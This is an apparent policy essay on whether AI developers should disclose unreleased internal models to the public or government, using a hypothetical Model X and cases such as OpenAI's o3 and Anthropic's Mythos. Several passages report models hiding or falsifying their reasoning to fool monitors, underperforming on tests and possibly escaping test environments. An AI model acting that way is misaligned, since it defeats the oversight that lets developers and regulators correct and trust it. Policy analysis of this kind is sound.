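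By June 2026 American policy had moved some way in this direction, as Forrest (2026) describes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. The June 2 executive order relies on classified tests, and a June 5 presidential memorandum made it policy to speed up the use of AI for national security and to keep "technical overmatch against our adversaries". Neither measure, as Forrest describes them, requires a company to hide a model. Forrest also notes that the government restricted Anthropic's models only after their release, and that acting that late won't always work. Officials who agree will want to act earlier, possibly before the public has heard of a model.

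This version of the argument can't justify keeping Model X from the government, which has to know about the model before it can decide to keep it secret.

### OpenAI's o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and published its test results, but did not say how the model worked or when customers might get it, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). OpenAI started sharing the model with outside safety testers the same day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

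The most striking score was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Rivals therefore learned that a large jump was possible. They also got a hint about method, since the model did better with more computing power.

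A month later, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its free reasoning model R1, which worried Silicon Valley, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*. The timing is weak evidence that the o3 announcement spurred DeepSeek on, because a month is very little time to build a frontier model and R1 was comparable to o1, an older OpenAI model that customers could already use. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

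The US government's response concerned access to OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled them, but gave no details. However, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes the machine-learning engineer Lewis Tunstall, who can't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs but thinks other labs' attempts to replicate R1 show that its method probably didn't need them.

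OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that this version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Outsiders had therefore been discussing for four months a version that customers never received.

### The olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Outsiders learned that a model could do this and that OpenAI would not release it for months, but not how to build one.

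Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result within days of OpenAI's announcement. Its system had worked on the same year's problems, so it must have existed before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI's announcement may have affected when Google published its result, but it can't have prompted Google to build the system.

Any market or government reaction is hard to identify. The clearest consequence was in the policy debate, where AI Frontiers used the model a month later as its leading example when it urged the US government to require more transparency about internal AI. Commentators had suspected for years that companies kept their best models to themselves, and they now had a specific example.

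Both OpenAI announcements weaken the companies' case for silence somewhat. OpenAI chose to tell its rivals what was achievable, months before it had anything to sell, presumably because it valued the publicity more than whatever advantage it gave up. This suggests that companies can often tolerate the harm from an announcement, though it doesn't prove that announcements are harmless, since a company can choose to make the ones that harm it least.

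### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos is the best test of the three, because Anthropic did keep it quiet, and because its hacking skills were what alarmed people.

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. It later explained in its system card that it held this review, its first before internal use, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. The most capable model in its latest public risk report was still the older Claude Opus 4.6.

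The secret lasted 30 days. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone. On March 26, Nolan reported on one of them, a draft announcement. Outsiders learned from the draft what the model was called, that Anthropic had finished training it, that it was expensive to run, and that Anthropic considered it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were already trying it.

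Investors reacted first, and shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies fell by 5% to 11%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*. This is the strongest evidence that news of a model's existence can do damage. But investors mainly feared that AI would reduce demand for security products, and the same fear had surfaced a month earlier, when Anthropic launched a security tool. The bank Berenberg said at the time that the functions under discussion were "not new in principle" (ShareCompare, 2026). The fall also shows a drawback of secrecy, because for 30 days anyone who knew about Mythos had information that could move share prices and that other investors lacked.

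On April 7 Anthropic announced its model Mythos and said it would not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic said Mythos had by then found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Later that month Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

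On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about Mythos at a meeting, as Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Officials could have called the meeting without any public announcement, because Anthropic had already been talking to the government about the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the meeting to those talks, although the timing suggests that the announcement prompted it. Forrest treats Mythos as part of the background to the June executive order, which came eight weeks later, but rapid progress in AI generally and its growing use in warfare were also part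 of that background.

OpenAI also appeared to respond quickly:

- A week after the announcement it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for approved security workers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).
- On April 21 it demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).
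- By May 7, tests suggested that its GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

Most of this was under way before April 7. OpenAI had launched its restricted-access program in February, before the leak, according to heise's *After Anthropic Mythos*. On April 10 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was already preparing a model, called "Spud" internally, that could match Mythos. Anthropic's news may have changed how OpenAI presented its models and whom it briefed, but it probably did little to make the models more capable.

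An incident also tested the argument about theft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They could use the model, but no one has reported that they copied its weights. Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web.

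The intrusion came on April 7, the day Anthropic both announced the model and widened access to dozens of organizations. A defender of silence could blame the announcement, but the wider access may also explain the timing. The group's forum existed to gather intelligence on unreleased models, so its members may not have needed an announcement to go looking. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Tech Brew (2026), and if that is true, keeping those models secret did not protect them.

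Staying silent until defenses were ready would have been difficult, because software makers can't prepare for a model they have never heard of. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and a secret shared that widely is unlikely to last.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, but some analysts were suspicious too. If they are right, companies that are free to choose when to speak will announce alarming capabilities when doing so helps sales and otherwise keep quiet.

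On June 9, two months after judging Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, lacked some of them. Three days later, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch both off.

### Would foreign governments find out anyway?

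Critics reply that secrecy fails against the adversaries who matter most, because a determined intelligence service will learn about Model X whether or not the company announces it. In their view, silence mainly keeps the public uninformed.

Secrets do leak from AI companies. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to any government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The people who gained unauthorized access to Mythos used it to build simple websites. If amateurs can get this far, and some secrets are exposed by accident, professional spies can probably do better.

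That is still an inference. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Mythos had "already been breached by China", but offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success. Nobody has shown publicly that a foreign intelligence service knew about Mythos during the 30 days before the leak. Successful spies don't announce what they know, so the lack of proof is weak evidence either way.

The reply also applies only to adversaries with good spies. A criminal gang or a small foreign developer may have no source inside the company, so silence about Model X could keep it hidden from them for the whole 100 days. Even a capable intelligence service might not learn of the model until day 60. How much that delay helps depends on whether the company uses it to improve its security.

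## The case for telling the public

People who want companies to announce their internal models worry mainly about who makes the decisions when nobody outside knows. Kokotajlo made this argument in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance that someone would build it before 2030. Much of the argument applies to a weaker model like Model X, if it does much of the work on its successor.

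### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. The leaders of an AGI project would want to wait longer, because disclosure could provoke a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead to an order to stop. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

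Secrecy limits how many people can check the system. A few dozen employees would have to find out whether it is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the president early, because a president already involved in the project will see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would then hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak.

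This group would face hard questions, such as whether the company's security team should use the system to work out which employees are leaking, and whether the company should pay for a redesign that makes the system's reasoning easier to monitor but the system less powerful. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious disputes about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no established theory predicts what goals a system will learn from its training.

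A mistake could also be hard to correct, because a capable AI system with the wrong goals might act to stop people from noticing them. Kokotajlo thinks a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

If developers do get AGI right, they will have enormous power. They could use the system to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for the risks they took while building it. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to misuse that power.

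Finally, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy achieves little, because rivals will race anyway and the Chinese government will find out. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

This last step is the weakest. American companies probably spy on one another less than governments do, and Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how much detailed test results would help them. Companies have also been less secretive so far than he predicts for AGI. Most of Anthropic's employees could use the internal models in Brinton's comparison, so thousands of people may know about a model long before customers do. But using a model doesn't give them any say in deciding whether it is safe.

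The point about small groups is stronger, and it doesn't depend on forecasts about AGI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on those tests. Financial auditors can apply existing accounting rules, but AI researchers are still working out what the rules should be, and they can do that better if many of them see the evidence.

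### What Kokotajlo and Ball would have companies publish

Kokotajlo would first ask chief executives to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments or regulations would then make that promise hard to break:

- Once its models reach certain benchmark scores, a company would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally, to look for faults and study alignment.
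- The company would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it isn't endangering the public, and would keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking the company first.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, and that some bad actors would learn some things sooner. The weights would stay private. He is less confident in these particular measures than in the argument for them.

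Some of these ideas go back to October 2024, when Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for TIME. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom had just vetoed, but agreed that the public can't deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building.

Their first proposal is the closest to a duty to announce Model X. When a developer first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, it would announce that it has reached the capability, but not how. The notice could go through a government institute that keeps the company's name confidential. On day 15 the public might learn that some American company has a model that finds software flaws better than any public one. Confidentiality could protect a little-known developer from thieves, although there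 are so few frontier developers that people could often guess the name. The proposal also would not reach a developer whose safety plan sets no threshold for hacking, because it would have nothing to report.

Ball and Kokotajlo also propose that companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, along with safety cases for internal models. Companies could redact trade secrets from the safety cases and wouldn't need a regulator's approval. The fourth proposal, based on the wording of SB 1047, is legal protection for employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law.

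The AI Futures Project has since gone much further. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* is part of a proposed deal between the United States and China that doesn't require them to trust each other. According to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, developers would immediately publish every algorithmic advance. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this partly because outside evaluators currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. But publishing every advance would reveal how models work, which is far more than is needed to tell the public that Model X exists.

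### From an announcement to a release

"Telling the public" can mean announcing a model, publishing its test results, giving outside researchers access to it, or releasing it to everyone. These have different benefits and drawbacks, and people who call for transparency don't always say which they want.

If the company only announced Model X on February 1, outsiders would know what to ask about but couldn't check the answers. If it also published test results, they would know roughly what the model can do, although the company would choose and run the tests. If it gave researchers access, they could repeat the tests and look for behavior that the company missed. They could also misuse the model or collect its answers to train another one, so the company would have to monitor them. A public release would give criminals access too, but it would also show how the model behaves in millions of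 situations that no tester would have thought of. The company could do all of this without sharing the weights.

Most disagreement about access is over who should get it. *Model access for third parties* argues that outside safety researchers and auditors should have the same models as the company's staff. It forecasts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and that the research advantage this gives insiders could grow from 2-fold to 60-fold as models improve. That possibility explains why safety researchers care about a gap of a few months.

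*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes that companies give rival labs access to any model they use internally. A company wants a model that is good at AI research partly because its competitors don't have one. If competitors could use the model too, its developer would gain less from having built it, and every company would have less reason to rush to automate research. Helping rivals, the usual objection to disclosure, is the purpose of this policy. The proposal has serious problems. It would probably speed up the field at first by helping companies that had fallen behind. A company could also give its rivals a weakened version or charge them absurdly high prices.

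*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving a limited group access probably cannot replace a public release, because wide public use does more to reveal what a model can do and make society aware of it.

### Releasing a model before it builds its successor

Some proposals would require companies to release a model before using it in AI research. They respond to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines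 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

The waiting period would do little to slow the developer of Model X. Staff got the model exactly 14 days after training ended, so the company already meets Anthropic's voluntary standard if the clock starts when training ends. A 60-day wait would keep Model X out of AI research until March 19 (day 47). A 90-day wait would keep it out until April 18 (day 77), only a week after the company planned to start training the successor. The wait itself wouldn't require the company to tell the public anything.

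Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to simulate a waiting period before researchers may use a new AI model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The simulation depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but this explanation is plausible.

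Under Patel's amendment, a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Even if the company released Model X on February 1, it would have to wait until May 2 (day 91) to use it on the successor. In practice the wait would be longer, because Patel wants companies to take time to build safeguards before release. Companies could still keep a model to themselves, as long as they didn't use it to build the next one.

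Under Brinton's simpler rule, companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development, with no fixed waiting period after release. The developer of Model X could therefore use it for this work only from the day of its release. Brinton admits that the rule wouldn't slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it is clear and would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favors releasing models before using them for internal research, at least when they can automate most or all of AI research.

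Patel wants a rule because he expects companies to release less as their models get better. Preparing a release takes staff away from research. A model that designs AI experiments doesn't need to make good slides or animated videos, but customers want both. Companies may also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. They may also come to depend less on customers. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. Outsiders can't check this estimate, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic is increasingly the most important user of its own models.

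A release would also help competitors, who could use the model for their own research or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models early, though it guesses that the benefits are larger. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would protect the company's lead but make the 90 days less informative, because the public couldn't test the model on the work the company most wants it to do. AdamYedidia supports Patel's amendment but is unconvinced that a trouble-free public period is good evidence that a model can safely build its successor.

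Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research if Fable was publicly available, but Fable had safeguards that Mythos lacked, so the public would mostly learn how well the safeguarded version works. A law would have to specify how similar the public and internal versions must be, and how much a company may change the internal one after release. Otherwise a company could release a much weaker relative of Model X and claim to have complied.

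### Models that staff consider too dangerous to release

A company that believes its best model is unsafe for the public would find a release rule hardest to follow. Mills's November Axios report on employees who hold this view drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix these problems. The companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new models.

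OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

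The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the report as one disgruntled employee's opinion, but they were anonymous, and Mills doesn't identify the models that worried them. The public therefore learned that worrying models existed, but not which ones, since when, or what they were doing. The description "far more powerful" also seems to conflict with Brinton's average gap of about 5 points, which is substantial but not that large. Both could be right, since Brinton's data cover only Anthropic and end in late September, two months before the Axios report.

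Patel replies to the employees that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch it corrupting the next model's training data. That failure would be worse, because the successor would be more capable. Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

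One reason a company may withhold a model is that it fears strangers will misuse it. A criminal might find a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets around the model's refusals, and have it write a cyberattack on a hospital. To prevent this, a company can train the model to refuse, scan requests with automatic filters and check customers' identities. These protections are mostly unnecessary for vetted employees who want to improve the company's software. A model whose safeguards are too weak for public release could therefore still be reasonably safe for a small research team, although a malicious employee would remain a danger.

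The company may also fear that the model will misbehave without being asked to. Keeping it inside the company offers little protection against that, because the company's own systems hold the model's weights, its training data and the code for its successor. Useful protections include isolating the model, restricting what it can change, and having people review its work. Patel is right about this kind of danger. Most of what Axios's sources described falls into this category, since a model that deceives its monitors is a problem no matter who is using it.

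In practice the two dangers overlap. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help a criminal, or use that skill to escape from a test environment. Monitors that read a model's reasoning help against both dangers, unless the model hides what it is thinking. Even if staff need different protections, the company may not have put them in place, as the researchers in Gioino's article warned.

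A company that withholds a model on safety grounds should have to name the danger. The developer of Model X could reasonably say that it needs time to stop strangers from using the model to attack software. If it said instead that it couldn't control Model X, it could hardly justify letting the model write its successor's code from day 70.

*Beware delaying public deployment* adds that holding back a model probably reduces misuse in the short term but may increase it over several years, because defenders learn about the danger later and society may face one large jump in capability instead of several smaller ones. The paper judged in mid-2026 that models like Mythos posed little risk of catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, though a stronger model could change that judgment.

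### What a public notice could contain

A company could publish much more than a model's name without releasing the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure. The list also covers publicly available models, because these can do dangerous work inside a company too.

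They would publish general summaries and give more sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The division below follows their suggestions, but for now they leave companies to decide exactly what belongs in each category.

| Subject | What the public could learn | What the company could share privately |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks for AI research; large differences from public models, for example in hacking; a rough indication of how much computing power goes to internal models | Exact computing figures; how the model is related to the company's public models, which could become public after a short delay |
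| Use | The kinds of work the model does; how much of its work on training systems a human expert reviews | The specific workflows; details of how independently the model works |
| Safety measures | The general methods of training and monitoring; whether staff have tried to defeat the safeguards; scores on tests for misaligned behavior | How particular monitors and filters work; weaknesses that testers found |
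| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; the worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond; roughly how many employees have access | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues pick four questions for companies that find 15 too many. What worrying behavior does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees any? How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? How much of the work on the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

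None of the four questions covers when staff started using a model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal models are in use and how long each has been running, but gave this lower priority than questions about tasks, independence and monitoring. That is reasonable for a regulator who already knows about the models, but the public doesn't know about them, and a company could answer all four questions with a general description of "our internal models" without revealing that Model X was new. A notice meant to end secrecy about a model's existence should therefore identify each model, at least by a code name, and say when its internal use began.

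They propose a new report after every significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. They prefer regular reports to the system cards published with releases, since internal use may be unrelated to a particular release. For Model X, the company might report on February 1 that researchers had started using a new model. It would update the report around day 15, when tests revealed the jump in hacking skill, and again on day 70, when the model started writing its successor's code.

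The day-15 update would be the most controversial, because it would reveal the kind of skill that gives a company its best reason for silence. Charnock and colleagues still include large differences in capability among their four priorities. They point out that Anthropic published its results for Mythos before any public release, but by then Project Glasswing was giving defenders access. The developer of Model X could announce the model on February 1 and withhold the hacking result while it arranged similar access for defenders.

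Outsiders would also need a way to check what the company wrote. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks, but think it has little incentive to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. That view is too optimistic for a model that only employees have used, because a false statement is risky only if someone can discover the truth. Embedded evaluators could compare the notice with the model, and employees could expose a false notice if the law protected them. Without either, readers of a notice about Model X would have to take the developer's word for almost everything in it.

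## The case for telling only the government

People who favor telling only the government think the state should know about every frontier model as soon as it works, while the public could find out at release or never. A confidential report wouldn't reveal the model to rivals or thieves, and the officials who received it could test the model instead of taking the company's word.

The reasons for telling the government are practical. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An outside evaluator could find that Model X is good at hacking, but probably only an intelligence agency would know that a foreign government was trying to steal it.

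### The "undisclosed-models loophole"

The America First Policy Institute made this argument most directly in July 2026, a month after the executive order and the export controls on Anthropic. It sees four problems with leaving undisclosed models out of such policies.

The main problem is that officials can't see the models. The institute regards each new capability as a national security event from the moment a model has it, and objects that thousands of employees may know about it before the government does. Thieves who stole a model could also have better hacking tools than defenders do, and staff could misuse it. The institute says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as 50% are unvetted Chinese nationals. That last figure is an upper guess, and nationality is poor evidence that somebody is a spy, but an employee of any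 nationality could misuse Model X. Finally, rules that name particular models, as the June export controls did, don't cover their successors.

Telling the government would solve the visibility problem and let officials update an order when a successor appears. It would do less about theft and insiders, because officials would still have to act on the information, for example by warning the company about a particular hacking group or giving the model to the people who defend power grids.

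### Three ways to inform officials

The America First Policy Institute offers three options. The simplest is to extend the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. The agencies that run it could declare that its clause on models "under development" gives the government immediate access to a company's best internal model. This needs no new law, but the company could still refuse. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations complained that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

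Under the second option, the president would require top companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury access to these models. The NSA could then use Model X to look for flaws in government networks before anybody else had a similar tool.

The third option is for companies to report periodically, for example every month, to the NSA, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The reports could contain benchmark scores, the computing power the company devotes to undisclosed models, and weaknesses in its models and infrastructure. Officials would get about three reports during Model X's 100 days, but not the model itself. The president could make this reporting mandatory or voluntary.

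The institute doesn't name a law that would let the president require any of this. Just Security argues that a mandatory licensing scheme would need a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly block a scheme without plausible statutory backing. Requiring access to a model is less drastic than licensing it, but a president still needs legal authority to compel a private company. President Biden's 2023 AI order set a precedent for compulsory reports by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that Congress must renew periodically, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Congress could also settle the matter. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require frontier developers to report their models'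 dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### Disputes about the trigger

Under all three options, a company would have to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified hacking benchmarks created under the executive order.

Suppose the company's best earlier model scores 70 on these benchmarks, and a partly trained version of Model X reaches 70 on January 8. The duty would begin that day, ten days before the main training run ends and more than three weeks before staff get the model. Counting ties is sensible, because once models get nearly every question right, a new one can't score much higher than the last. But it also means that 40 slightly different versions of Model X would all qualify if each scored 70.

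The America First Policy Institute expects companies to try to avoid the trigger. They might alter a model slightly, or say that they don't intend to release that version. Neither would work, because the trigger applies regardless of the model's stage of development or the company's plans for it.

A developer could still argue about a model's score, which depends on the tools the model has and how much computing power it may use, as OpenAI's o3 showed on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The company could test Model X with little computing power, get 68, and report nothing. It could also dismiss a small difference between two scores as statistical noise. And it might be wrong in good faith, because models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests to hide what they can do, as Maheshwari and colleagues warn.

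A more basic difficulty is that the benchmarks are classified. Employees without security clearances presumably can't run them, and the government can't run them on a model it doesn't know about. The requirement to give access partly solves this by including models "likely to become covered if tested". The developer of Model X would then have to act on its own unclassified results from day 15, though it could dispute what "likely" means. It would be simpler to require a report whenever a model sets a company record on an agreed set of unclassified tests, and run the classified tests later.

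The benchmarks also cover only hacking. If Model X were far better than its predecessor at AI research but slightly worse at hacking, the company wouldn't have to file a report. The institute would add benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become good enough, but it doesn't propose one for AI research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because capabilities now come from the model, the software around it and computing power together. A covered company would report regularly on whatever it was running. This would avoid many of the arguments about versions, because nobody would have to decide which of the 40 counted.

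### Three other plans

Delaney and Acharya, who wrote the 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, want the government to require companies to share more information about their most capable internal systems, including how they use them and plan to protect them. CAISI would also extend its voluntary tests to earlier stages of development. In return, the government would help with security by sharing intelligence on attackers' methods, staging mock attacks like those a foreign state might attempt, and helping companies reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. Delaney and Acharya think SL5 would be too expensive for any one company. They also suggest that key staff might need security clearances. The government's help gives companies a reason to cooperate, which a reporting requirement alone doesn't. But the essay leaves open how often companies would report and what should happen if a report is alarming.

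Delaney also co-wrote the April 2026 guide by Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The guide is much more specific about timing. It covers models that are riskier than anything the developer has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or were trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Under its proposal, the developer writes a safety case assessing whether the model or a malicious employee has the means, motive, and opportunity to cause harm. If any of these three factors gets worse, the developer should update the regulator within 14 days. If nothing has changed for three months, it sends a routine report.

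For Model X, the first report would be due by February 15 (day 15), since the company has no safety case for a model this capable. Hacking results arrive the same day and show that the model has greater means to cause harm, so an update would be due by March 1 (day 29). When Model X starts writing its successor's code on day 70, it gains more opportunities for sabotage, and another update would be due by April 25 (day 84). The 14-day deadline is a weakness, because staff could use the model for two weeks before any regulator read why the company considered it safe.

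The guide advises companies on complying with the laws of California, New York and the EU, so it creates no new duties and gives the federal government no information. It also sets a fairly lenient standard, since a company would only have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. As public models become more dangerous, that standard becomes easier to meet.

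In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The proposal is meant to show federal officials whether AI is speeding up its own development. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that it appeared while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

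Two months earlier, in August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had described a detailed system for such disclosures in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The system borrows from the rules for listed companies. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research. The reports would include figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work and the share of that work reviewed by a person. The rules would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Because the threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, the rules could apply to a company that has no product on sale.

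The four-day report on Model X would probably be due around day 74, after the model starts writing its successor's code. The blueprint doesn't expressly require companies to report that a new model exists, but officials could find out in other ways. Each company's safety framework would have to state when it will notify federal authorities about dangerous capabilities, including hacking, and government examiners would inspect internal models as well as public ones.

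The blueprint also gives officials much more power than the other plans do. Senior officials could order a company to stop developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Model X's test scores alone might not meet that standard, but evidence that it had broken out of a test environment probably would.

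| Plan | Who receives the information | What they receive | How often | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute: extended voluntary framework | The agencies that run the framework | Access to the model | When the model matches or beats the company's best | None new; the company can refuse |
| America First Policy Institute: required access | Agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury | Access to the model | When the model matches or beats the company's best | A presidential requirement, if a statute supports it |
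| America First Policy Institute: periodic reports | NSA, Treasury, CAISI and other offices | Scores, computing power, weaknesses | For example, monthly | None new |
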